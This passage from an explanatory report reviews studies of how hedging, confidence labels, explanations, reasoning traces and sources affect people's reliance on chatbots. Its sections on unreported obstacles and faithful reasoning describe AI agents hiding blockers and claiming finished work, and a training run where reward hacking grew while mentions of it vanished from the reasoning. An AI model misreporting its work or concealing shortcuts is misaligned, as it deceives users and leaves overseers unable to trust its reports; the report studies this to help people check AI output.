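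This is among the best evidence that presentation can improve discernment, because only the wording around the answers changed. It also shows that people pay attention to expressed confidence when they have little other information. But the researchers matched the words to the probabilities after collecting the ratings, whereas a chatbot would have to do this as it wrote. Even perfect wording can only give users the information the model has, so someone who relied entirely on the wording could do no better than the model's own AUC.

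### "I'm not sure, but"

Wording that matches an AI's confidence should help people because it contains information about the answer. Kim and colleagues removed that information in their experiment, and hedging still helped.

Researchers gave 404 Americans eight hard yes-or-no questions about medicine. Most also saw answers from a fictional AI search engine. The researchers had adapted these from answers that Microsoft's Copilot in Bing gave in July 2023. Half of the answers participants saw were wrong. For two groups, half of the answers began with a hedge, either in the first person ("I'm not sure, but it seems…") or impersonal ("It's not clear, but it seems…"). The researchers chose at random which answers to hedge, so a hedged answer was no more likely to be wrong than any other. Participants could follow links in the answers or search the web.

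| | No hedging | First-person hedging | Impersonal hedging | No AI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gave the same answer as the AI | 80.9% | 74.8% | 77.6% | 58.4% |
| Gave the right answer | 63.9% | 72.8% | 67.9% | 74.2% |
| Confidence in the AI's answers (1–5) | 3.95 | 3.66 | 3.80 | – |
| Willingness to use the system (1–5) | 3.25 | 2.91 | 3.36 | – |

First-person hedging raised people's accuracy by about nine percentage points. Because half of the AI's answers were right, the agreement and accuracy rates can be used to estimate how often people accepted right and wrong answers. Without hedging, they accepted about 95% of the right answers and 67% of the wrong ones. With first-person hedging, they accepted about 98% and 52%. These figures are rough because the averages come from a statistical model rather than raw counts. Kim and colleagues likewise found in an exploratory analysis that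 the gain came from people accepting fewer wrong answers. Many general warnings, by contrast, make people reject more right answers too.

The hedges contained no clue, so people must have found the clues elsewhere. Participants in the first-person group said they had done their own web search for 34% of the hedged answers and 23% of the others. Several said they searched or opened the links when the AI seemed uncertain. The hedges apparently prompted people to check, on questions where checking was possible.

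First-person hedging seems to have helped people even on questions where the AI didn't hedge. People in the first-person group were right on 75.7% of the questions with a hedged answer and 73.6% of the others, a difference that was not significant. People who saw no hedging were right on only 63.9%. A few "I'm not sure" answers may have made people more careful with everything the system told them.

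Compared with no hedging, only first-person hedging had statistically significant effects on participants' accuracy and their agreement with the system. Kim and colleagues conclude that wording matters, and they advise developers to test it with users before release. But the two kinds of hedging did not differ significantly on either measure. Within each group, agreement was lower for hedged answers than for unhedged ones, and the gap was larger with impersonal wording (84.7% to 70.9%) than with first-person wording (79.5% to 73.4%). The only clear difference between the two was that people were less willing to use a system that hedged in the first person, with phrases like "I'm not sure."

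People without AI did slightly better than any group that had it, and 93% of them searched the web. Almost anything that sends people back to a search engine will help when an AI is wrong half the time, but if it is right 98% of the time, hedging half its answers at random would mostly make people check answers that were already right.

### Confidence scores

A displayed confidence score avoids the ambiguity of "probably", but people can follow it too closely. Fregosi and colleagues gave 184 people 20 difficult logic puzzles. For each puzzle, participants chose one of five answers, saw a supposed AI's suggestion labelled as high, medium or low confidence, and could then change their answer. The researchers had scripted the suggestions, and half were right. In a pilot, people working alone got about 26% right.

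On eight puzzles, the AI gave what the researchers call calibrated advice, with high confidence in right suggestions and low confidence in wrong ones. They reversed the confidence labels on seven others, and the AI expressed medium confidence on the remaining five. Accuracy rose by 20 percentage points with calibrated advice and by only 2 points with reversed labels.

Fregosi and colleagues report people's mistakes as odds. Converted to percentages, these show how much the label mattered:

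| The AI's confidence | Switched to a right answer when the suggestion was right | Gave up a right answer when the suggestion was wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| High | 65% | 32% |
| Low | 14% | 12% |

Labeling the AI's answers low-confidence did serious harm when those answers were right. People who had the wrong answer then switched to the AI's answer only 14% of the time.

The 20-point gain is probably close to the maximum for such labels. In this experiment, "calibrated" meant that the label matched the truth on every puzzle, which is perfect discrimination. Real models, with AUCs of 0.70 to 0.85, will attach high confidence to some wrong answers, and the table's first row suggests that these errors will do damage.

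Every participant saw both kinds of advice from the same system. Excluding the medium labels, the AI's confidence labels were accurate on eight puzzles and misleading on seven, so overall they were almost useless, but people followed them anyway. The experiment therefore shows that people believe confidence labels whether or not they are accurate, which makes an inaccurate label worse than none. It doesn't show that people can recognise a well-calibrated system.

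### What developers ask of their models

The two developers with the leading models have both written down how their models should handle uncertainty. OpenAI does this in its Model Spec, which it revised in October 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* (2026) organises the rules around five values. One of these is honesty and transparency, which means that a model should be truthful about what it knows, does and is uncertain about, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026). Under a new section on human oversight, models should also make errors and risks visible, according to KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026).

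Under Anthropic's constitution for Claude, the model should express calibrated confidence, conveying neither more nor less than it has, and acknowledge when it is uncertain or doesn't know. A model that hedges an answer it has good grounds for breaks this rule just as much as one that claims confidence it doesn't have.

In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz describes OpenAI's document as principles and rules of action, and Anthropic's as centred on character and virtue. OpenAI also ranks its rules. Mowshowitz noted in *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0* that "Express uncertainty" was only a guideline in the February 2025 version, ranked below "Do not lie". A guideline is a weak default that a model may set aside if the context implies that the user wants something else. The ranking makes some sense, because a person who asks for a punchy advertisement doesn't want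 it full of caveats. But a model can avoid lying and still leave out a doubt that the reader needs to know about.

These documents describe the companies' aims. KIberblick quotes OpenAI's own statement that its models in use "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec". OpenAI has also published tests on its alignment blog of how well its models comply. The later GPT-5 models scored in the mid-to-high 80s overall, and honesty and transparency were among the areas that had improved. The overall score averages over many rules, so it doesn't show how often a model hides a doubt.

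Following a rule also doesn't give a model information it lacks. A model might follow Anthropic's rule, conveying exactly the confidence it has, and still name the wrong plug without expressing doubt because nothing in its processing of the photograph lowered its confidence.

### Obstacles that go unreported

People increasingly give AI whole tasks and see only a report at the end. Suppose a tenant asks an AI agent to read her scanned lease and write to her landlord about every repair he owes her. One page of the scan won't open. The agent writes the letter from the other pages and reports that the task is done, without mentioning the missing page.

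The agent had the error message in its record of the job, so it only had to report it and didn't have to estimate a probability. The omission may be worse for the tenant than a missing hedge, because she could reread a doubtful sentence but can't tell from the letter that a repair has been left out.

*Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026) reports that OpenAI's two new models scored about the same as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests and took fewer improper actions in simulated office work. But in two tests they more often failed to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. Adding instructions in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, substantially reduced the omissions.

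OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) calls this behaviour "blocker deception". In *What GPT-6.2 Astra's hidden failures mean for you*, Owen (2026) cites a news report that Astra was twice as likely to hide coding failures, but points out that the headline omits what Astra was compared with. A doubling could also mean a rise from 1% to 2% or from 20% to 40%, which would call for very different levels of caution. In either case, Owen advises users to treat the agent's statement that the work is finished as a claim to check, by running the tests themselves and reading the changes.

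Less than three weeks after OpenAI published a version of its Model Spec that asks models to be truthful about what they do, it released models that were less forthcoming in these tests than their predecessor. OpenAI did disclose the results, and it had presumably done much of the training before it finished the new text. The models scored about the same as their predecessor on the other tests, but Mowshowitz (2026) argues in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* that tests become more misleading as models get more capable, so a model that only matches its predecessor's scores may be less well aligned.

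The effect of the Codex instructions suggests that the models can report obstacles but don't reliably do so unless asked. A user can try the same thing by ending a request with "List anything you couldn't open, find or finish." This won't reveal mistakes that the agent missed.

Overconfidence makes those missed mistakes more likely. *Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization* (2026) argues that miscalibration matters especially for agents, which repeatedly decide whether to act, gather evidence, verify a result or ask for help. A tenant using a chatbot decides for herself whether an answer needs checking, but an agent makes many of those decisions for her, so she may never see the doubtful step. If the agent's confidence grows during the job, as the Claude Sonnet models' did in Barkan and colleagues' tests, it will be most confident when it writes its report.

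### Whether people learn to ignore hedging

If a chatbot hedges constantly, its users may stop noticing the hedges. Parasuraman and Riley found that false alarms teach people to ignore a system, and a hedge on a right answer is a kind of false alarm. This is a good objection, and the tenant's 50 letters and 50 plugs show when it applies. As usual, she scores plus one for accepting a right answer and minus three for accepting a wrong one.

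| What the chatbot hedges | Hedged answers that are right | Her best policy | Points |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Everything | 79% | Accept everything | 16 |
| All the plugs | 60% | Reject hedged answers | 46 |
| All the plugs and 25 letters | 73% | Reject hedged answers | 23 |
| All the plugs and 40 letters | 77% | Accept everything | 16 |

Until the chatbot hedges more than about 32 of the 50 letters, each needless hedge loses her a good letter. Past that point, hedged answers are right more than 75% of the time, and she does best to ignore the hedges. A user who does this has correctly learned, rather than grown lazy, because the hedges no longer separate answers she should accept from answers she shouldn't.

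The experiments don't show people ignoring hedges. In Kim and colleagues' study, participants still relied less on hedged answers, although half the answers were hedged. In Fregosi and colleagues' study, participants followed labels that were nearly worthless. But a session of eight questions or 20 puzzles is too short for people to get into the habit of ignoring hedges, particularly if they rarely find out which answers were wrong. Someone who uses a chatbot daily for a year has far more chances to notice that nothing bad happens when she skips the caveats.

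Developers also have a commercial reason to make their systems hedge too little. Participants were less willing to use the system that wrote "I'm not sure", and Fregosi and colleagues' participants rated advice as more useful when it was given with high confidence (2.48 on a four-point scale, against 1.87 for low). Both systems were wrong half the time, so users would have been right to want to use them less. But a company that compares two versions of its chatbot by how much people like them would tend to choose the one that sounds more confident.

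The objection is therefore an argument for hedging selectively, which a chatbot can do only as well as its confidence separates right answers from wrong ones (its discrimination). A model with an AUC near 0.70 that hedges enough to cover most of its errors will also hedge many right answers, and users will learn to ignore the hedges. The developer of such a model might do better to reserve doubts for kinds of task on which testing has found a high error rate, such as reading photographs of cables. The doubt can also be specific. "I can't see where the grey cable goes after it passes behind the desk" tells the tenant what to check in the photograph and which cable to trace by hand. Unlike a general disclaimer, it would not make sense attached to an unrelated answer, such as a letter to her landlord.

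## Showing explanations, reasoning and sources

If the tenant asks her chatbot why it chose the plug on the left, it will give her a reason, for example that the router's cable is the thin black one, which passes behind the desk leg and ends at the left-hand socket. This explanation comes from the same misreading of the photograph as the answer, so it will probably support the wrong plug. It still looks more useful than "I'm not sure", because she can compare it with what she sees.

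*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) uses "explanation" to mean the supporting details an LLM gives with its answer. These details are meant to show that the answer is correct. They may not describe how the model arrived at it, though many readers will assume they do.

### Why an explanation can persuade without informing

Explanations help people tell right answers from wrong ones only if the explanations of wrong answers look worse, but an LLM's explanations of right and wrong answers can look much the same. Kim and colleagues needed explanations of wrong answers for an experiment, so they asked ChatGPT, running GPT-4o, why each of 12 wrong answers was correct. It explained all 12, and only three of the explanations contained contradictions. The explanations were similar to those it gave when the researchers simply asked the questions.

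Before chatbots became common, Bansal, Wu and colleagues' *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2020) found that explanations made people more likely to accept an AI's recommendation whether or not it was right. Participants did three kinds of task with help from an AI about as accurate as they were. People and AI together did better than either alone, but adding explanations didn't increase the benefit.

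Earlier experiments found that explanations improved people's results, but only when the AI alone was more accurate than both the people and the best human-AI team. In that case, people do better just by accepting more of the AI's advice, so even an explanation with no useful information can seem to help.

Kim and colleagues discuss several reasons why explanations persuade people. People may not read them closely and may judge by how fluent or expert they sound. Some may trust a system just because it explains itself, and others may lack the knowledge to spot flaws. Training can add to the effect, because developers often tune LLMs on people's preferences, and people tend to prefer longer, more detailed answers.

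In a preliminary study with 16 people, one participant said that the more explanation ChatGPT gave, the more they could rely on the answer. That is a fair rule for judging a colleague, since most people find it hard to invent a detailed argument about something they don't understand, but an LLM can produce a detailed explanation in seconds whether or not its answer is reliable.

### Explanations and sources for right and wrong answers

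In August 2024, Kim and colleagues gave 308 Americans eight hard factual questions with two possible answers each, such as whether more than two-thirds of South America's population lives in Brazil. A fictional assistant called Theta answered all eight, and half of its answers were wrong. Some answers came with an explanation, some with three links to sources, some with both and some with neither. Participants could open the links but were asked not to search the web themselves.

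| What came with the answer | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers | Participants' overall accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% | 44.5% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | 47.7% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 52.6% |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% | 51.5% |

People who saw only the answer accepted wrong answers more often than right ones. The researchers had deliberately chosen questions that fewer than half of a pilot group got right, so the wrong answer usually seemed more plausible.

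When answers had no sources, explanations raised acceptance of right answers by 11 points and of wrong answers by about 5. The difference between those increases could be due to chance, so this is at best weak evidence that explanations improved people's judgement. Explanations also made people more confident when Theta was wrong, from 4.92 to 5.47 on a seven-point scale.

Sources alone did better, raising acceptance of right answers by 6 points and lowering acceptance of wrong answers by 10. The difference between these effects was statistically significant (p = 0.002). Few of the ways of presenting AI in this report have improved both figures. However, people accepted wrong answers that had both sources and an explanation almost as often as wrong answers that had neither.

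Most participants (189 of 308) never opened a source link, while 45 opened at least one every time they could. When Theta was wrong, people who opened a source gave the right answer 37.0% of the time, compared with 24.2% for those who had sources but didn't open them. Those who opened one may have been more careful to begin with, and they still accepted 63% of the wrong answers. They also spent about a minute longer on the question.

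The sources in this experiment were all real and relevant, and they tended to be accurate even when Theta's answer was wrong, so a reader could often find the contradiction. In their written comments, 45 participants said they had overruled Theta because the sources contradicted it. Checking a link may help less in ordinary use, since Kim and colleagues cite an evaluation of AI search engines that found many inaccurate sources and unsupported statements.

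Another 29 participants said they had rejected answers because they lacked sources. The researchers had assigned sources at random, so a missing source did not indicate a wrong answer.

Contradictions inside an explanation were a better clue. In one case, Theta said that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then gave Brazil's population as 213 million and the continent's as 430 million, which is about half. People still accepted 69.7% of the wrong answers with a self-contradictory explanation, compared with 83.3% of those with a consistent one. The contradictions occurred naturally in the explanations for three questions, so something else about those questions may have made people doubtful. But contradictions also made people more doubtful in the earlier experiment with companion and machine videos, where they were inserted on purpose.

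### Five ways to present the same answer

Many current models write a reasoning trace before they answer. Users may see the whole trace, a summary of it, or an explanation that a model writes afterwards. Palod and colleagues compared these using hard maths, physics and chemistry problems from the entrance exam for India's top engineering colleges. The participants were high-school graduates, who knew enough to follow an explanation but usually not enough to solve the problem.

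DeepSeek R1, a reasoning model, had answered the problems. Each participant judged eight of its answers, half of them wrong, and earned 25 cents for each correct judgement. The researchers assigned 25 people to each of five groups:

- the answer alone
- the answer with R1's full reasoning trace
- the answer with a summary of the trace, similar to what OpenAI, Google and Anthropic show their users
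- the answer with a one-sided explanation, in which another model, DeepSeek V3, argued that it was right
- the answer with a two-sided explanation, in which DeepSeek V3 gave reasons why it might be right and why it might be wrong

Their main measure was the false-trust rate:

false-trust rate = wrong answers accepted ÷ all answers accepted

The table below adds d′, the measure of sensitivity from signal detection theory, calculated from the first two columns.

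| What people saw | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers | False-trust rate | Correct judgements | d′ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Answer alone | 60.4% | 54.2% | 47.3% | 53.8% | 0.16 |
| Full reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 41.9% | 60.4% | 0.57 |
| Summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% | 43.6% | 56.2% | 0.39 |
| One-sided explanation | 74.0% | 58.0% | 43.9% | 58.3% | 0.44 |
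| Two-sided explanation | 67.7% | 46.9% | 40.9% | 60.4% | 0.54 |

According to the paper's abstract, only two-sided explanations genuinely improved people's ability to tell right answers from wrong ones, but the table doesn't support this. People who saw the full trace judged correctly just as often as those who saw the two-sided explanation, and their d′ was slightly higher. The two-sided explanation did have the lowest false-trust rate, by one percentage point.

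The table also doesn't support the paper's claim that reasoning traces and one-sided explanations increased false trust compared with the answer alone. The answer alone had the highest false-trust rate. Palod and colleagues attribute this to participants knowing too little to judge an answer without an explanation. With reasoning traces, participants accepted far more right answers than with the answer alone, and about the same number of wrong ones.

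These differences may be due to chance. Each group made about 200 judgements, so the gap in accuracy between two groups has a standard error of about five percentage points, and the largest gap was under seven. The experiment can't reliably rank the four kinds of explanation, or show that any of them helped.

Even if the figures are right, the best choice depends on how often the AI is right. Suppose people accepted answers at the same rates from a chatbot that is right 80% of the time. Under the tenant's usual scoring, she would gain about 28 points from 100 answers with the full trace, 26 with the two-sided explanation, 16 with the answer alone, and 20 if she accepted everything. If the chatbot were right only half the time, as in the experiment, she would lose fewer points with the two-sided explanation than with the trace, but she would do better to reject every answer.

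### Feeling that one understands

After each problem, participants who saw an explanation said whether it had helped them understand how the AI reached its answer. They said yes for 83.0% of the one-sided explanations, 72.4% of the two-sided ones, 64.0% of the summaries and 56.5% of the full traces.

The one-sided explanations therefore ranked first, although they couldn't have shown how R1 reached its answer. DeepSeek V3 wrote them from only the question and the answer, and was told to explain why the answer was correct. The traces R1 wrote while working out its answers ranked last. People seem to have been rating how clear the argument was.

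That feeling of understanding was also a poor guide to whether the answer was right. When people found a reasoning trace helpful, they accepted 86.7% of the answers and correctly judged 55.8% of them. When they didn't, they accepted 35.6% and correctly judged 66.7%. Most of the answers whose traces people found unhelpful were wrong, so trouble following a trace may have been a useful warning.

How much people knew about a problem also seems to have mattered. Those who thought they could solve it with more time judged 64.0% of answers correctly with a two-sided explanation and 47.4% with the answer alone, perhaps because they knew enough to follow up an objection. Those who said they couldn't solve the problem did slightly better with the full trace (58.9%) than with the two-sided explanation (56.7%). People who already knew the answer did best with the AI's answer alone (80.0%), although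 these groups are small.

The quality of the objections probably matters too. Palod and colleagues print a two-sided explanation for an integral that R1 had solved correctly. The case against the answer lists mistakes that somebody could make, such as getting a sign wrong, but gives no evidence that R1 had made them. A model could raise such objections to any solution, and if it does, they are no more informative than "AI can make mistakes". Objections are informative only if they are stronger when the answer is wrong.

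### When the reader knows something the AI doesn't

Good reasoning can still lead to a wrong answer if the AI lacks an important fact. For example, the tenant may know that she swapped two plugs after taking the photograph. She should then overrule the chatbot, no matter how well it traced the cables.

Chen, Gao and Liang (2025), in *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge*, tested whether people do this. They asked 752 participants to act as hiring managers and decide on 40 invented candidates with advice from Gemini 2.5 Pro. For the first 20, the participants and the AI both had scores for education and experience. For the other 20, the participants also had a score for personality fit, which counted most in the formula that determined the right decision. The researchers told them that the AI didn't have this score.

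Participants made a decision on their own, saw the AI's recommendation, and then made a final decision. One group saw the words "AI is thinking" in place of the AI's reasoning. A second group saw a short version of the reasoning, with one line of argument, and a third saw a longer version with three.

| | No reasoning | Short reasoning | Long reasoning |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Agreed with the AI when both had the same information | 88.7% | 90.0% | 90.7% |
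| Agreed with the AI when they had the extra score | 77.3% | 81.3% | 81.7% |
| Improvement in accuracy with the extra score | 18.2% | 16.2% | 15.0% |

People who saw the AI's reasoning deferred to the AI more, even when they knew it lacked the most important fact. Long reasoning was no more persuasive than short reasoning, which suggests that a company couldn't solve the problem just by shortening it. Participants had already committed to their own decisions, so the effect also can't be explained by people using the AI to avoid thinking.

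"Crowds out" is a strong description of this result, because every group agreed with the AI much less once its members had the extra score, so people were still using what they knew. The last row of the table measures improvement from the first 20 candidates to the last 20. Seeing reasoning had modestly raised accuracy on the first 20, where the AI was the better judge. The groups that saw it improved less partly because they started from a higher level, so their smaller improvement overstates the harm to their later decisions.

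The task was also artificial, since real managers don't choose candidates by a fixed formula. Chen, Gao and Liang note that experts might resist the AI more because they trust their own knowledge, or resist it less if it used their field's jargon.

### Flaws that readers miss

Reading a model's reasoning would be more useful if people could spot its flaws. In Park, Deng and colleagues' *Critical or Compliant?* (2025), 800 people each saw one picture with a short text about a social situation, a model's verdict on whether the behaviour was acceptable, and the reasoning behind it. The researchers had checked that some explanations were sound, and had altered others by removing an important step, inserting a contradiction or inventing a detail. Participants said whether the reasoning contained an error, then rated from 1 to 7 how much they agreed with the verdict and how much they trusted the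 system.

| Explanation | Said it contained an error | Agreement with the verdict | Trust |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sound | 15.5% | 4.21 | 3.23 |
| Missing step | 39.4% | 4.00 | 2.86 |
| Contradiction | 69.0% | 3.52 | 2.33 |
| Invented detail | 66.3% | 3.38 | 2.22 |

Readers missed about a third of the contradictions and invented details, but 60% of the missing steps. Missing steps are harder to notice than contradictions, which are visible on the page, because the reader has to work out what the argument needed. Some readers may also have thought the missing step was too obvious to mention. When the researchers examined unaltered reasoning from six models, missing steps were the most common flaw.

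People who missed a flaw agreed with the verdict and trusted the system about as much as people who saw sound reasoning. In 27.5% of the cases with a missing step, the participant missed the flaw and reported high agreement or trust. These participants were asked directly whether there was an error, so someone skimming a chatbot's reasoning would probably notice even less.

Tone also affected how often people reported an error. They did so for 50.4% of explanations with hedged wording, 47.0% with neutral wording and 40.5% with confident wording. These averages appear to include the sound explanations, so confident wording may have made people less inclined to report any error, without making them worse at telling sound reasoning from flawed. Confident wording had no clear effect on agreement or trust.

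The verdicts were about moral questions, on which people can reasonably disagree. The study therefore shows how well people find flaws in an argument rather than wrong answers, since a flawed argument can have a true conclusion. Palod and colleagues cite research in which the correctness of a model's reasoning trace was only loosely related to the correctness of its answer.

Asking another model to check the reasoning helps with some flaws more than others. Missing steps were also the hardest flaw to catch for the six models that Park and colleagues tested, which caught between 30% and 68% of them. The wording of the request made a large difference. Asking generally about errors caught 31% of missing steps, while listing the possible kinds of error caught 79%, both with false alarms on 20% of the sound explanations. Asking specifically about missing steps caught 90% but raised false alarms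 on half of the sound explanations.

### Whether the reasoning is a record

An explanation is faithful if it reports what actually produced the answer. This is separate from whether it gives good reasons for the answer. Suppose the chatbot picks the left plug because routers are often on the left in its training photographs, but writes that it followed the black cable. The explanation is unfaithful even if the black cable does lead to the left plug. If the chatbot had written "I guessed, because routers are often on the left", the explanation would be faithful, and the tenant would know not to rely on the answer.

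A reasoning trace can omit some of what influenced a model's answer, although it seems more likely to be faithful than an explanation written afterwards, because the model writes it before the answer and writing it improves the answer. Developers train models to reach good answers, and a trace can help with that without being complete. Palod and colleagues cite experiments in which traces did not have to make sense to a reader to lead to correct answers. They also cite a study in which people who saw one explanation at a time trusted answers with unfaithful explanations as much as answers with genuine ones.

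According to Anthropic's *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025), readable reasoning helps safety researchers check on models, but they can't assume that it is complete.

A training run at Google shows how a model's written reasoning can become less faithful. During training, a model earns rewards for solving tasks, but it may find a shortcut that earns the reward without properly doing the task, such as writing a program that passes its tests without solving the problem. Researchers call this reward hacking. In this run, Google trained the model on its written reasoning as well as its solutions, so the reasoning could also affect its reward.

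Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes results from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). Over the run, words related to hacking became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, while signs of hacking in its solutions became 26% more common. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. If the signs of hacking are a fair measure of how many shortcuts it took, the number of unmentioned ones roughly quadrupled. Anyone who judged the model by its reasoning alone would have thought it was taking fewer shortcuts.

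In a comparable run where the training process no longer had access to the reasoning, the model kept mentioning shortcuts about as often as before. This is good evidence that training on the reasoning caused the change. The run was small and not part of any model Google released, so 36.4% is not an estimate of how often Gemini hides a shortcut from users.

Leaving the reasoning out of training in this way removes one cause of unfaithfulness, but models may also differ in how much they can control what they write in their reasoning. Cheng reports that Gemini 3.1 Pro has more of this control than any current model, and that nobody knew this when it came out because no test for it existed yet. A model with more control could presumably leave more out of its reasoning.

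A difficulty that appears in a model's reasoning is therefore better evidence than the absence of one. If the trace includes "the cable disappears behind the desk, so I'll assume it goes left", the tenant has good reason to doubt the answer. But she can't conclude that there was no difficulty just because the trace doesn't show one. She may also be reading a summary, which can omit a difficulty that appeared in the full trace.

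She should also distinguish claims in the reasoning about the world from claims about the model's own work. She can check "Clause 14 makes the landlord responsible for the heating" against her lease, however the chatbot arrived at it. "I compared your letter with every page of the lease" is a claim about what the chatbot did, so she can't check it by reading the lease. The agent that skipped a page it couldn't open might have written the same sentence, so she would need a record from the software of which pages the agent opened.

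### When an explanation does help

*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues that explanations help people make decisions only as far as they let people verify the AI's answer. On this view, describing the AI's reasoning is not valuable in itself. The paper also argues that most tasks don't allow easy verification, whatever kind of explanation the AI gives, so we shouldn't expect a better style of explanation to help everywhere.

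This theory fits the experiments fairly well. Sources gave people something outside the AI to compare its answer with, and contradictions let them see that something was wrong without outside knowledge. A plausible paragraph with no sources or contradictions mostly made them more willing to agree. The theory doesn't easily explain why people who couldn't solve the exam problems seemed to do better with a full reasoning trace, but this may be due to chance.

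In the preliminary study by Kim and colleagues, participants gave the right answer in 11 cases where ChatGPT was wrong. In seven of those cases, the participant had checked a source. One question asked how many grains of rice would be on the last square of a Go board if the number doubled on each square. ChatGPT assumed the wrong board size. The participant at first accepted the answer, then looked at the sources, found the mistake and corrected it. They didn't have to redo all of the reasoning, because the error was in one fact that was easy to look up.

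Asking for more explanation helped less. The same participants went through their questions again with suggested follow-up requests, such as "Explain why your answer may be wrong." They changed their final answer in only three of 47 cases, each time from wrong to right. They became more confident in 19 cases and less confident in eight. The sample was small, so this is only tentative evidence that further conversation can reassure users more than it corrects them.

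The tenant's usual scoring shows the value of an easier check. Suppose checking always reveals whether an answer is right, and she then accepts right answers and rejects wrong ones.

| | Average points without checking | Average points with a free check | The most a check is worth |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A letter (98% right) | 0.92 | 0.98 | 0.06 |
| A plug (60% right) | 0 | 0.60 | 0.60 |

Without checking, she accepts letters and rejects plugs. If crawling under the desk to trace every cable is as bad for her as losing one point, she won't do it for either. Suppose the chatbot writes, "I chose the left plug because its cable has a white label near the socket, like the one on your router." She can look for the label in a few seconds. If that is only as bad as losing 0.1 points, checking the plug becomes worthwhile, but checking the letter still isn't. The detail has to bear on whether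 the answer is right, and a white label doesn't if every cable has one.

The same test applies to the letter. If she uses it to threaten to withhold rent, a mistake could harm her far more than losing three points would. A chatbot that quotes the repairs clause and gives its page number lets her check the quote against the original in a minute. A longer argument about tenants' rights might convince her more, but she would need a lawyer to check it.

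When users can't easily check an answer, showing them the case against it may be the next best option. The experiment by Palod and colleagues gives some reason to try this, since people who saw two-sided explanations accepted the fewest wrong answers, but the advantage could be due to chance. The objection should be specific to the answer, such as "Two black cables cross behind the desk, and I may have confused them." A system could also reserve objections for users who seem too trusting. Either way, if the model doesn't detect that the cables cross, its case against the left plug will be as poorly informed as its case for it.

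## Prompting people to check before they accept

A chatbot could tell the tenant what to look for, such as a white label on the router's cable, and she could still pull out the plug without looking. So some designers try to change how people make the decision as well as what they read. A program can ask for the user's own answer first, hold back the AI's answer for half a minute, or hide it until they click a button. Researchers call these cognitive forcing functions. They interrupt quick, habitual judgement so that people think the decision through. Doctors already use some, such as checklists and a short "time-out" before settling on a diagnosis.

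### Answering first, waiting or asking

Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested three forcing functions with 199 people. Participants looked at photographs of meals, picked out the ingredient highest in carbohydrates, and replaced it with a low-carbohydrate one that tasted similar. A simulated AI suggested and explained a replacement, but in a quarter of the meals it missed the ingredient highest in carbohydrates.

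Some people saw the suggestion immediately. Others saw it only after making their own choice, waiting 30 seconds, or clicking to reveal it. These three designs did not differ significantly from one another, so the table combines them.

| | No AI | Suggestion shown at once | Forcing function |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Found the right ingredient, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Found it when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
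| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |

With forcing, people's success on the meals the AI got wrong more than tripled, but their overall success hardly changed. The averages imply that success on the meals the AI got right fell from about 72% to 67%. That small loss on many meals roughly cancelled the larger gain on a few, and would have outweighed it if the AI had been more accurate. Still, people followed wrong suggestions much less often and right ones only slightly less often, so they may have become a little more discerning as well as more wary. But they still did far worse on the meals the AI got wrong than people who had no AI.

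Buçinca and colleagues checked whether forcing mainly helps people with a high need for cognition, who enjoy effortful thinking. When the AI was wrong, these people chose the best complete swap 11% of the time with forcing and 2% without. People with a low need for cognition did so 6% and 3% of the time, a difference that could be due to chance. But both groups improved by similar amounts at finding the ingredient to remove (21 and 17 percentage points), so the benefit of forcing differed mainly in the harder part of the task.

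The people who liked and trusted the system most tended to do worst when it was wrong, so users' preferences are a poor guide to choosing a design, as they are with hedging.

In many experiments on AI advice, including the one on hotel reviews by Schemmer and colleagues, participants answer first so that researchers can see whether they switch after seeing the AI's advice. Answering first is itself a forcing function, so these participants may be more careful than someone who asks a chatbot before thinking about the question.

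### Why people skip the check

Buçinca and colleagues attribute overreliance to mental shortcuts, in which people form a general idea of how good the AI is and apply it without examining each suggestion. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, argue that people choose, though not always consciously, among doing the task themselves, verifying the AI's answer and simply accepting it, and that they tend towards whichever seems to offer the most benefit for the effort.

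Five experiments tested this with 731 people, who solved mazes with a simulated AI. Explanations did not reduce overreliance when the mazes were easy, but they did when the mazes were harder, because checking the AI was then much less work than solving the maze. Overreliance also fell when the explanations were easier to follow and when a right answer paid more. In the last experiment, people put a higher cash value on explanations that were easy to understand or that came with harder mazes.

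This account helps explain why AI explanations have so often failed. Checking an AI's explanation of a reading-comprehension answer takes about as much effort as reading the passage, so the explanation saves the reader no effort. Explanations are more useful for a maze, because following a route is far easier than finding one.

It also suggests why a forced wait can work. The wait removes the incentive to skip thinking, because users can't finish sooner that way, though it doesn't make thinking any easier.

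However, people can only weigh the benefits they know about. Suppose the tenant believes that her chatbot names the right plug 95% of the time, when the true figure is 60%. Under her usual scoring, a perfect check is worth 0.60 points, but she would value it at only 0.15. If she refused a check that would take 0.3 points off her score, she would be acting sensibly on a false belief, though an observer would call her lazy. A pause would give her time to think, but it wouldn't correct that belief.

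### Three interventions compared

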